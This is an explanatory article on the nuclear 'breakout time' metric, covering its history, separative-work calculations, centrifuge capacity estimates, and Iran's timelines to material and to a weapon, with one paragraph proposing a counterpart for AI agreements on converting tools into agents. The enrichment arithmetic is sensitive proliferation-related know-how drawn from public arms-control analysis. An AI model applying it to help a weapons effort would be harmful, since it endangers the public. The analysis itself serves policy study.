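# Breakout Time: The Nuclear Metric and a Possible Counterpart for AI

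## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is an estimate of how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon, starting from the nuclear material and equipment it already has. Governments and analysts mostly apply it to countries that have promised never to build a bomb but run civilian nuclear programs that could supply the material for one. Iran is the best-known case. Every country technically has a breakout time, as the Arms Control Association noted in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). If a country has no plant that can make bomb material, the estimate includes the years needed to build the plant.

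### Uranium, plutonium and the treaty

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the slightly lighter form that fuels a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises that share, usually with gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride (a gas of uranium and fluorine) at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, and the gas nearer the center becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators pipe large numbers of them together in cascades, with each stage feeding the next.

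Fuel for power plants usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched, and "weapons-grade" normally means at least 90%, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Natural uranium contains about 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment there are 24, and at 20% only four, so an enrichment plant has removed most of the unwanted atoms long before the material is weapons-grade. The work isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but the Arms Control Association estimates that reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90%. Some research reactors burn 20% fuel, so a country can have a civilian reason to enrich that far.

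Plutonium is another route to a bomb that doesn't require enrichment. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel until someone separates it chemically, a process called reprocessing. This is easier in principle than sorting atoms by weight, but spent fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind thick shielding. Reprocessing also has a civilian use, because some reactors can run on the recovered plutonium. Iran never had a separation plant, and its heavy-water reactor at Arak was years from completion before the 2015 nuclear deal, so arguments about Iran's breakout time are nearly always about uranium.

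Analysts usually take the amount needed for "one weapon" from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The agency sets it at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. (The Arms Control Association's 2020 brief mistakenly gives 4 kg for plutonium.) The 25 kg counts only the uranium-235, so at 90% enrichment the total is 25 ÷ 0.9, or about 28 kg of uranium metal. Harvard's Belfer Center gives that figure in *3. Uranium*, a chapter of its guide to the 2015 deal, and adds that the same uranium in gas form weighs about 40 kg.

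A significant quantity is a planning convention. It differs from a critical mass, the physical minimum for a chain reaction, and includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. States with nuclear arsenals have built warheads with less than a significant quantity. Cochran writes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the IAEA's advisers offered the values behind its detection goals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Breakout estimates rely on this convention, so assuming a bomb that needs less uranium shortens the breakout time even if nothing in the country has changed.

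Breakout time is easy to confuse with "conversion time" in the IAEA glossary, which is the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb, assuming that all the facilities and non-nuclear components already exist. Conversion time ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal to 3–12 months for uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235.

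All of this equipment can be lawful. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire them and requires those states to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection meant to verify that nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2022), counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that point. Article IV of the treaty also recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy, which many governments read as covering enrichment and reprocessing. Critics have disputed that reading since the 1970s. As long as it prevails in practice, a country can install centrifuges, stockpile enriched uranium, declare every kilogram and pass every inspection while getting closer to a bomb, and breakout time measures how close it is.

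### Bomb material or a finished bomb

Breakout time is usually defined as ending when a country has enough material for a bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, called this the commonly accepted meaning in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written as the 2015 deal neared completion. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, specifies the endpoint for Iran as enough uranium hexafluoride gas for one bomb. Engineers would still have to weaponize the material, which means turning the gas into metal, shaping the metal into a core, assembling the core with explosives and detonators, and fitting the result to a missile or another delivery system.

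The time a country needs to build a finished weapon is better called time to a weapon, though some people call this "breakout" too. Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, complained that the word's meaning is often unclear or inconsistent. He separated a legal sense, in which a state breaks out of its commitments under the NPT, from a technical one, in which it reaches "nuclear weapons capability" before diplomacy or force can stop it. He noted that opinions differ on what counts as capability, although most accept the moment when the country has enough material for one device.

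Building a weapon can take much longer than producing the material for it. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough material for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). In 2022 a State Department official had estimated that the remaining weaponization steps would take about a year. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need several months to produce a weapon, but he didn't explain his assumptions. Both estimates were far longer than a week, so describing Iran as "a week from a bomb" would have been badly wrong.

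A country can work on the bomb's other parts while its centrifuges are running, so the total time is not always the sum of the two intervals. When the 2015 deal was concluded, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need about a year for the material and about a year for the other steps. It assumed Iran could do both at once, so its total estimate was also about a year.

News coverage still confuses producing weapons-grade uranium with building a bomb. In May 2026 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee that Iran was "a small number of weeks" from enriching its stock to weapons-grade, and that weaponization would have to follow. The headline of Air Force Times' *Energy secretary* described Iran as "frighteningly close" to a nuclear weapon, while JNS headlined its report on the same testimony *Iran ‘frighteningly close’ to weapons-grade uranium, US energy secretary says*.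 The Air Force Times article later mentioned that weaponization would take months more, but someone who read only the headline would have thought Iran was weeks from a bomb, rather than from the material for one. This mistake matters most when governments are considering military action. The Arms Control Association warns that it exaggerates how immediate the danger is, and that treating the production of the material as the last chance to intervene can become an argument for a strike.

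There is still a decent case for measuring only the time needed to produce the fissile material. Producing it is arguably the hardest and most expensive part of building a weapon, and it happens in large plants where inspectors can count the machines and stocks. Weaponization is easier to hide and harder to quantify. A material-only figure also lets negotiators compare one set of limits with another. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* grants this advantage but objects that the figure oversimplifies. Breakout time is therefore a reasonable measure of an enrichment program, though it poorly predicts when a country will have a usable weapon.

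### Sneak-out and latency

A breakout estimate normally assumes that the country uses its declared plants, where inspectors are likely to notice. A country could instead build secret plants, which analysts call a sneak-out. US intelligence long considered this the more likely path for Iran. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization, argued before the 2015 deal that virtually every country seeking the bomb over the previous three decades had taken this path, citing North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania. North Korea is a mixed case, since it also withdrew openly from the NPT in 2003. Iran's record supports the concern about secret plants, because it built both of its enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, in secret and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies had exposed them.

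Outsiders cannot calculate a sneak-out time in the same way, because they don't know how many centrifuges a secret plant has or how much uranium it holds. According to the Congressional Research Service, the one-year estimate attached to the 2015 deal left out any covert program, so it could not fully measure Iran's potential to produce weapons. A country with a long breakout time at its declared sites could still have a much shorter path somewhere else.

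Nuclear latency, a broader idea than breakout time, is the condition of a country that has the expertise, technology and facilities to build nuclear weapons but hasn't built any. Japan is the usual example. Scott Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, framed the latency question as how quickly governments with different levels of nuclear expertise and technology could develop a weapon if they chose to. Breakout time covers only part of the time needed to develop a weapon. For example, a latent country may have skilled engineers but a long breakout time because it has no enrichment plant, while another may have plenty of enriched uranium but little idea how to build a warhead.

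Neither latency nor breakout time shows what a government intends. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran shortened its breakout time from about 12 months to three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association. Over that period, the State Department found no sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

### From timely warning to Iran's centrifuges

The worry behind the metric is older than Iran's program. Civilian nuclear energy makes bombs "easier, quicker and cheaper" to get, according to RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy*. The paper cites Indian Prime Minister Nehru's claim that his country's civilian program would allow it to detonate a weapon within 18 months at modest extra cost. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using Canadian and American assistance supplied for peaceful purposes.

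Two years later the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that many countries would soon be able to come within hours of a bomb without clearly breaking their agreements. Inspectors looked for diversion, the removal of material from its declared use. A government that separated plutonium for its reactors and kept it in a declared store had diverted nothing, so inspectors would have nothing to report until it was too late to act. Wohlstetter thought effective control required other governments to learn of a move toward the bomb early enough to respond.

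Congress wrote a version of this principle, known as "timely warning", into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Before then, Washington had approved foreign requests to reprocess American-supplied fuel "almost as a matter of course", according to *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019). The Act required officials to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country responsible could turn the material into an explosive device. Senator John Glenn, one of the main sponsors, thought no other part of the Act mattered more for preventing proliferation.

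The statute didn't explain how to measure any of this. Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff director, supplied a method, which Congress's audit office reproduced in a legal opinion, GAO's *B-219816* (1988). He began with the time a country would need to turn diverted material into an explosive device. (He called this conversion time, but his version runs all the way to a device, unlike the IAEA's.) Subtracting the time it takes to detect the diversion gives the warning time:

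warning time = conversion time − detection time

A warning is timely if it leaves enough time to organize an effective diplomatic response. Suppose a country needs 30 days to make the device and the diversion is detected after ten. That leaves 20 days of warning, which is enough for a response that takes two weeks but not for one that takes two months.

When the executive branch approved plutonium transfers to Switzerland and Japan in the 1980s, it cited the countries' good non-proliferation credentials and close relations with the United States. Glenn objected that these factors had nothing to do with how fast either country could build a bomb. GAO concluded that officials could lawfully consider political factors but could not let them override the technical assessment. It also found that the reports Congress had received contained too little analysis of timely warning.

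Iran's construction of centrifuge plants in the early 2000s shifted attention from plutonium in spent fuel to uranium enrichment. Weiss had measured the time from a diversion to an explosive device, but analysts of Iran's program measured the time from a decision to enrich for a bomb to having enough weapons-grade uranium for one. They could estimate this from the country's centrifuges and uranium stocks. A State Department official later said that by the time of the 2015 negotiations, breakout had become "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals.

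Some authors who propose limits on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the metric because they too worry that permitted technology may be easy to turn into what an agreement would forbid. An AI tool answers or predicts when asked and leaves the next action to a person, while an AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. If an agreement allowed tools and restricted agents, its members would need to know how quickly someone could turn a tool into an agent, and whether anybody else would find out in time.

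## Calculating the time from centrifuges and uranium stocks

Calculating a breakout time for uranium is mostly a matter of division. Analysts work out how much enrichment work one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium requires, divide it by the work the country's centrifuges can do in a year, and add the time it takes to get the plant ready:

breakout time = (work required ÷ yearly capacity) + set-up time

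Enrichment work is measured in separative work units (SWU). Nearly everyone uses the same method, so when published estimates disagree, it is usually because their inputs differ. To see how much each input matters, suppose a country has a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and wants 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment, which comes to 27.8 kg of uranium. All the figures for this example plant come from the equations below and assume that natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235.

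### The uranium and the work

An enrichment plant splits one stream of uranium into two. Feed goes in, and two streams come out: the product, which is richer in uranium-235, and the tails, which are the depleted leftovers. If no material leaks or sticks to the pipes, what goes in equals what comes out:

F = P + T

F·f = P·p + T·t

F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, while f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in each (so p is 0.9 for 90% product). The first equation balances all the uranium and the second balances the uranium-235 alone. Together they give the amount of feed needed for each kilogram of product:

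F ÷ P = (p − t) ÷ (f − t)

With natural uranium as feed and 0.3% tails, this is 0.897 ÷ 0.00411, or about 218. The example country therefore needs about 6,060 kg of natural uranium to make its 27.8 kg, and about 6,030 kg comes out as tails.

The amount of work depends on the same masses and enrichment levels:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and V is the "value function", which assigns a number to each enrichment level x. V is zero when the two isotopes are present in equal amounts and grows as the material approaches a single isotope, so it measures how thoroughly the isotopes in a kilogram are separated. The formula adds the separation in the two streams leaving the plant and subtracts the separation already present in the feed.

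In the example, V is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for natural uranium. Multiplying each by its mass gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU. The product accounts for only 49 SWU of that. Almost all the work comes from removing a little uranium-235 from each kilogram of six tonnes of uranium.

Even physicists have trouble with the formula. In *SWU for U and Me*, Bernstein (2009) traces the unit to an unpublished paper that Paul Dirac wrote in 1941, and the usual derivation to Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls a year later. They took the change in entropy from separating a mixed gas and divided it by the share of molecule pairs that contain one molecule of each kind. Bernstein could not see why that division should apply to a centrifuge, which acts on individual molecules. He also warned that the value function gives only the minimum work, not the work actually required.

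Still, the SWU is useful because it measures both the work a job requires and the work a machine can do. The physicist Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that the technology doesn't affect how many SWU a given job takes, only how many each machine delivers. *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2009), from the Federation of American Scientists, compares an enrichment plant to a pump, which can lift a lot of water a little way or a little water a long way. Similarly, a plant can enrich a lot of uranium slightly for a reactor or a little uranium a great deal for a bomb.

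The example plant can do 5,000 SWU a year, so 5,360 SWU takes it 1.07 years, or about 13 months.

That answer assumes 0.3% tails. If the operators push the uranium through faster and leave 0.4% in the tails, they need 4,730 SWU and about 11 months, which saves about a month and a half. They also need 8,000 kg of natural uranium, a third more than before. According to Holdren, commercial plants choose tails of 0.2 to 0.4%, depending on whether uranium or enrichment is more expensive. A government rushing to make a bomb would probably accept the waste if it had uranium to spare.

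The "work for one bomb" therefore varies a good deal between sources, even though none of them made an arithmetic mistake. FAS put it at 6,400 SWU for the same 27.8 kg, which is consistent with tails of about 0.2%. Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet used about 5,000 SWU for 27 kg. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (2015) used about 4,000 SWU, because it assumed a bomb core of 16 kg and a 20% loss in processing, so the centrifuges had to produce only 20 kg. The example plant would need more than 15 months to do the work in the FAS estimate and less than ten for the Wisconsin Project's.

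### Starting from enriched uranium

A country that already has enriched uranium has done part of the work. At 3.67% enrichment, the most the 2015 deal allowed Iran, 681 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Making those 681 kg takes about 59% of the 5,360 SWU in the example. Making enough 20% uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235 takes about 89%, and making enough 60% uranium takes about 97%.

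Published shares differ slightly from these, mostly because some uranium-235 is lost to the tails again in the second round of enrichment. The country therefore has to start with somewhat more than 25 kg of uranium-235, and that larger stock represents more work already done. With 0.3% tails, the example country needs 739 kg of 3.67% uranium and has done 64% of the work before it starts. Henderson's 2021 Washington Institute article used a spreadsheet by the weapons physicist Richard Garwin and assumed 0.4% tails. It found that making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 170.42 SWU from natural uranium, 63.29 from 3.67% uranium and 17.70 from 19.75% uranium, which means about 63% of the work is done at 3.67% and 90% at 19.75%. Holdren calculated 71% for a 5% stock when the aim is 93% uranium.

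The table shows the enrichment work still needed to produce 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium and the calculated time this would take at 5,000 SWU a year, excluding set-up time.

| Starting uranium | Tails | Uranium fed in | Work left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 12.9 months |
| Natural | 0.4% | 8,000 kg | 4,730 SWU | 11.4 months |
| 3.67% | 0.3% | 739 kg | 1,920 SWU | 4.6 months |
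| 3.67% | 1% | 926 kg | 1,290 SWU | 3.1 months |
| 20% | 2% | 136 kg | 340 SWU | 25 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4.5 days |

The tails get richer toward the bottom of the table because extracting the last uranium-235 makes little sense for a country in a hurry. Starting from 60%, stripping the tails down to 0.3% would save only 7 kg of feed but double the work, to 126 SWU. The country can also keep tails that still contain 20% uranium-235 and enrich them later.

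Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 3.67% takes much more work than enriching it from 60% to 90%. This is partly because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed early, as the atom counts given earlier suggest.

Counting atoms exaggerates the effect, however. By 5% enrichment a plant has removed about 87% of the atoms it needs to remove, but it has done only about 70% of the work, according to NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019). Reaching 20% takes another 20% of the work, and reaching weapons-grade takes the last 10%. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.)

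Each pass through a centrifuge multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a small and roughly constant factor. That ratio has to rise about fivefold between natural uranium and 3.67%, then six- or sevenfold to reach 20%, sixfold to reach 60% and sixfold again to reach 90%. The four stages therefore need similar numbers of passes, but the later stages process much less uranium. The example country starts with six tonnes but needs only about 740 kg at 3.67%, about 130 kg at 20%, and less than 50 kg at 60%. Calculating each stage's exact share of the work still requires the formula, because some uranium leaves as tails throughout each stage.

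This is why a stockpile can matter more than the number of centrifuges. Doubling the example plant's capacity to 10,000 SWU a year would cut its breakout time to about six and a half months if it started from natural uranium. Starting with only 49 kg of uranium enriched to 60% would cut the time to days, with no new centrifuges.

The stock has to be large enough, though. If the country had only half of the 739 kg of 3.67% uranium it needs, it would have to make the other half of its bomb material from natural uranium. This would take about 3,640 SWU in total, and nearly nine months instead of 4.6. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) puts the amount needed for its version of one bomb at about 1,250 kg of gas at 3.5%, or 900 kg at 4.5%. News reports described a stock of around 1,000 kg as a "key threshold" for this reason. A country just short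 of it can still break out, but has to put some natural uranium through an extra stage of enrichment.

Several smaller questions affect how much of a stock really counts:

- **Gas or uranium.** Uranium hexafluoride weighs about one and a half times as much as the uranium in it. The 739 kg in the example is about 1,090 kg of gas, so confusing the two weights makes a stockpile look half as large again.
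- **Chemical form.** Centrifuges can take only gas. The Wisconsin Project counted 16,142 kg of low-enriched gas that Iran had produced by November 2015, but only 8,306 kg was still gas. Iran had used the rest or turned it into other forms. It could turn some of those back into gas, but that would take time.
- **Exact enrichment.** Inspectors often report material as enriched "up to" a level. Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's website on Iran, assumed in an analysis after the June 2025 strikes that uranium "up to 60%" was really 54%. Albright and Burkhard found that using 4.5% instead of 3.5% uranium can shorten breakout by 15 to 20%.
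- **Usable levels.** Albright and Burkhard left out uranium below 2%, because cascades would need changes to handle it and it would save little or no time.

### How much the machines can do

Analysts usually estimate yearly capacity by multiplying the number of centrifuges by the SWU each one delivers per year. Inspectors can count the centrifuges, but the output of each is harder to know, and any error in that figure produces a corresponding error in the estimated breakout time.

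Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, is the best understood. Heinonen gave its performance at Iran's two main plants as 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, and the Wisconsin Project calculated about 0.79 from production at Natanz. Earlier estimates were lower, and FAS used 0.5 in 2009. If the example plant consisted of 5,000 IR-1s, it would need about 13 months at 1 SWU per machine, 17 months at 0.75 and 26 months at 0.5.

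More than a decade of inspection reports supports the IR-1 figure, and the United States reportedly had its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions, according to the Arms Control Association. Dividing a plant's production by its number of machines can still give a misleading estimate of each machine's output. The Wisconsin Project notes that the number running when inspectors visit may differ from the number running the rest of the time. A rise in production might mean better machines or more of them in use. Iran could also have deliberately run its machines below their full output, in which case the record would understate what they could do in a breakout.

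The newer models have a much shorter public record, and estimates of their output vary more. For the IR-2m, Henderson gave a range of 3 to 5 SWU a year and Heinonen used 5. Albright and Burkhard derived about 3.6 from inspectors' data on a working cascade of 164 machines, while Iran Watch assumed 4. Iran Watch inferred the output of the IR-6, a later design, from how Iran was using it. In 2022 Iran had two cascades of IR-6s making 5% uranium to feed its IR-1s, and each IR-6 had to deliver at least 6.6 SWU a year to supply enough. Holdren gives 6 to 10 for Iran's newest generation, far below the 50 SWU of a typical modern commercial machine.

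The range of output estimates for the IR-2m alone is enough to change a policy conclusion. A plant with 1,400 of them would take about 15 months to make the example country's material at 3 SWU per machine a year, but only nine months at 5 SWU. Albright and Burkhard cite an earlier study of a hypothetical secret plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, fed with uranium enriched to 3.5%. That study estimated 4.5 months at the low figure and 2.2 months at the high one.

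Errors in different inputs can also cancel out, so agreement between estimates is less reassuring than it looks. In 2015 Heinonen and the Wisconsin Project estimated how long Iran's roughly 9,000 operating IR-1s would need to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium. Heinonen's answer was six to seven months, and the Wisconsin Project's was 6.8. But Heinonen assumed about 5,000 SWU of work and 1 SWU per machine per year, while the Wisconsin Project assumed about 4,000 SWU and 0.79 SWU per machine per year, and these differences nearly cancel out. Their estimates did differ when they started from Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium instead, with Heinonen estimating three months and the Wisconsin Project 1.6.

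### What the ideal formula leaves out

The times in the table assume an ideal plant, where no machine fails and no work is wasted. Henderson acknowledged that his spreadsheet figures assume perfect performance. Albright and Burkhard argue that simple ideal calculations seriously underestimate the time Iran would need, because its cascades are small by commercial standards and far from ideal.

One reason is that operators build a cascade for a particular job. Civilian and military plants can use the same machines connected by different piping, as FAS's *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* explains. To make weapons-grade uranium, a country with cascades for reactor fuel can reconnect them, or it can leave them mostly as they are and run the uranium through again. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated both approaches for a typical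 first-generation machine, starting from natural and from enriched uranium. Neither approach is as efficient as a plant designed for weapons-grade uranium from the start.

Albright and Burkhard correct for this with results from computer simulations by their institute and centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia. Before the 2015 deal took effect, Iran had over 18,000 IR-1s and plenty of 3.5% uranium, and they calculated a breakout time of 2.2 months, including two weeks of set-up. At 0.8 SWU per machine, the ideal formula would give about one month (arithmetic). Even without the set-up time, their estimate is more than 50% longer than that. With a similar increase, the example plant would need about five months instead of three, starting from 3.67% uranium.

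Set-up adds a fixed delay, however much enrichment work remains. Operators have to change the connections, fill the cascades with gas, and run them for a while before taking out any product. Albright and Burkhard allowed about two weeks for this in several estimates and two-thirds of a month in another. Two weeks adds little to a 13-month breakout, but if the example plant starts with 60% uranium, it would extend the breakout from four and a half days to more than 18. So when an estimate is only a few days, the reader should check whether it includes set-up, which may take longer than the enrichment. Building and equipping a new secret plant would add an even longer delay, which Iran Watch excluded from its estimates.

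Centrifuges can also break, particularly when operators stop them or change how they run. If a tenth of the example plant's machines failed at the start and nobody replaced them, its capacity would fall to 4,500 SWU a year and its breakout time would rise from 13 months to a little over 14. If the plant started with 60% uranium, the same breakage would add only half a day.

Some uranium never reaches the bomb because it sticks to equipment or is lost when engineers turn gas into metal and machine it. Analysts must avoid counting these losses twice. The IAEA's 25 kg already includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, whereas the Wisconsin Project started with 16 kg in the finished core and added its own allowance. Assuming another 20% loss on top of the IAEA's figure would lengthen the example from 13 to 16 months, probably without good reason. It is also a mistake to read the IAEA's 25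 kg as the total weight of uranium. Albright and Burkhard use 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in total, but they say that this differs from the IAEA's definition. With their figure, the example plant would need about 11.6 months instead of 12.9.

Most of these corrections make the time longer, but some choices make it shorter. For example, a country could install more centrifuges during the breakout. A serious dispute later arose over the 2015 deal's one-year figure, about whether to count centrifuges in storage and how quickly the country could bring them back into use.

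Albright and Burkhard describe their result as a realistic minimum, or a "credible worst-case estimate", and not as the time Iran would most likely take. They include known limits such as breakage and inefficient cascades, but not every setback Iran's program has suffered, because the program might do better next time. This approach is sensible for planning for the worst, but an analyst who wants the most likely time should expect a longer one. Comparing a "minimum" from one source with a "best estimate" from another will make the sources seem to disagree when they may not.

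### More than one bomb

A country would probably want several bombs, since one untested weapon isn't much of a deterrent. Multiplying the time for the first bomb by the number of bombs can overestimate or underestimate the total time.

A second bomb's worth of uranium can take less time than the first because the country has to set up its plant only once. Starting from 60% uranium, the example plant would have enough for one bomb after about 18 days and for a second four and a half days later. Albright and Burkhard note that the second would also take less time if Iran were adding centrifuges throughout and had enough enriched uranium to continue. If the example plant started from natural uranium and gained 500 SWU of yearly capacity every month, it would need about nine months for the first bomb's worth and another six for the second (arithmetic).

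Production slows once the most enriched uranium runs out. With 100 kg of 60% uranium, the example country could make material for two bombs at that fast pace. For a third, it would have to use its 20% tails and any other uranium it had. If that other uranium were enriched to only 3.67%, making the material for the third bomb would take about three months.

Henderson calculated that a plant of 6,000 SWU a year, fed with 19.75% uranium, could theoretically make 338 kg of 90% uranium in a year. That is 12 significant quantities, so he inferred a breakout time of one month. One month is right for the first bomb, but making all 12 would require starting with about 1,570 kg of 19.75% uranium (arithmetic). A country with less would soon have to slow down.

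Iran Watch avoids this by stating how much uranium each case uses. It estimated how long a hypothetical secret site with 3,132 advanced centrifuges would take to enrich enough uranium for five bombs, the number Iran had aimed for in its weapons program before 2004. Once the site was ready, the work would take about 15 days from 60% enriched uranium, 153 days from 5% and 496 days from natural uranium. The analysis presents these as minimum times, but it assumes 0.3% tails throughout. With 20% tails, the 60% case would need about 260 SWU instead of 560 and take about a week instead of 15 days, but it would use 206 kg of the stock instead of 167 kg (arithmetic).

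Iran Watch's earlier *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimated that Iran might be able to enrich enough uranium for five weapons within about a week, and enough for eight in less than two weeks. At the pace of the first five, eight would take about 11 days, but the pace slows once the most highly enriched uranium runs out.

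## From enriched uranium to a usable weapon

Once a country has enough weapons-grade uranium gas for a bomb, it still has to turn the gas into a weapon, and it may want to test that weapon. How long this takes depends mostly on how much of the work the country did beforehand.

### Which stages have to wait for the uranium

Only some stages of weaponization need the bomb material. Converting the gas to metal, shaping the core and final assembly have to follow enrichment, in that order. Engineers can make the non-nuclear parts and adapt a missile years earlier, and they can practice the metalwork with other uranium. Iran has produced a small amount of 20% enriched uranium metal at its civilian site in Esfahan. In *How quickly could Iran make nuclear weapons today?*, Albright (2024) counts this as an example of such preparation.

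Inspectors can watch a declared enrichment plant, but a country can hide most of the later work in small or existing military buildings. A nuclear test would be harder to hide, and the Arms Control Association says that American intelligence and the international network of sensors monitoring for nuclear explosions would very likely detect one.

Countries developing nuclear weapons have typically tested them several times, particularly to perfect the smaller, lighter designs that missiles need. Iran has never tested one. A country that skips testing saves time and keeps its secret longer, but it must rely on an untested weapon.

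### Preparation and the critical path

In any project with stages that can overlap, the total time is the length of the longest chain of stages that have to follow one another. Planners call this chain the critical path. For a bomb that doesn't have to fit on a missile, a simple version is:

time to a weapon = max(enrichment + core, other parts) + final assembly

"Max" means the longer of the two. "Enrichment" includes setting up the plant, "core" covers converting the uranium to metal and shaping it, and "other parts" is the remaining work on the non-nuclear components.

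Two hypothetical countries each have the 5,000-SWU example plant and enough 60% enriched uranium for one bomb, so both have a breakout time of about three weeks. In this example, the core takes six weeks, final assembly takes three, and making the other parts from scratch takes 50. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real program. The prepared country finished its other parts years ago, while the unprepared country has not started.

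Prepared: max(3 + 6, 0) + 3 = 12 weeks

Unprepared: max(3 + 6, 50) + 3 = 53 weeks

The work that the prepared country did in advance adds nothing to its total. The unprepared country has the same breakout time, but its total is more than four times as long. It could leave its centrifuges alone for the first 41 weeks without finishing any later.

If both countries have only natural uranium, enrichment takes about 58 weeks, including set-up, and the difference disappears:

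| Starting uranium | Breakout time | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 weeks | 12 weeks | 53 weeks |
| Natural | 58 weeks | 67 weeks | 67 weeks |

The unprepared country now has time to make its other parts while it waits for the uranium.

American estimates for Iran show a similar pattern. Before the 2015 deal, when Iran needed two to three months to make the material, a witness told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it would need up to a year to make a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. The deal lengthened the time for the material to a year, but the estimate for a weapon stayed at about a year. That estimate must be approximate, because nobody can finish the core before the uranium is ready. Taken literally, these figures mean the deal barely changed Iran's time to a weapon.

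The deal did protect against the consequences of underestimating Iran's weaponization work. Before the deal, if Iran had secretly finished much more of that work than American agencies believed, it could have built a bomb within a few months. Under the deal's limits, it would still have needed about a year, unless it had another source of material.

### What Iran had already done

Any estimate of Iran's time to a weapon therefore depends on a judgment about its earlier weapons work. In December 2007 the US government released the main findings of a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment by its intelligence agencies. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had been developing nuclear weapons under government direction until it halted the program in the fall of 2003. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program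 by mid-2007.

A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization and secret uranium work. It excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which was continuing. The agencies also judged that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a bomb and had the capacity "eventually" to produce one. The Arms Control Association later summarized this as a finding that Iran already had a nuclear weapons capability, which is stronger than the original wording.

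The halt hardly affected the agencies' timetable, because enrichment was then the slower part of the program and weaponization could have caught up. The agencies thought Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by late 2009 at the earliest, but they considered that very unlikely and a date between 2010 and 2015 more likely. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council responsible for the estimate, called this uranium the "pacing element" in Iran's program.

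In *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study for the CIA, Treverton (2013) criticizes the published findings for never explaining this. Most readers noticed only that Iran had "halted" its program. President Bush later wrote that European, Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions faded, even though the enrichment that had prompted the sanctions continued.

The IAEA published its evidence in an annex to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). The agency had over a thousand pages of documents from one member state, information from more than ten countries, and its own interviews and satellite images. The evidence concerned military-linked purchases, undeclared ways of producing nuclear material, documents from a clandestine supply network, and work on an Iranian weapon design, including tests of components. Some of these activities also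 had civilian uses, but others were specific to nuclear weapons.

The agency found the information credible overall. Iran had rejected much of the same material in 2008, in a 117-page reply that called the documents forged and the data fabricated. The annex's timeline largely matched the American estimate. It described a structured program before the end of 2003, but added that some work had continued afterward and might still be under way.

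When the IAEA closed its investigation in December 2015, it concluded that Iran's weapons work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) stressed that the agency had also found that Iran developed several weapon components, and that some work lasted into 2009.

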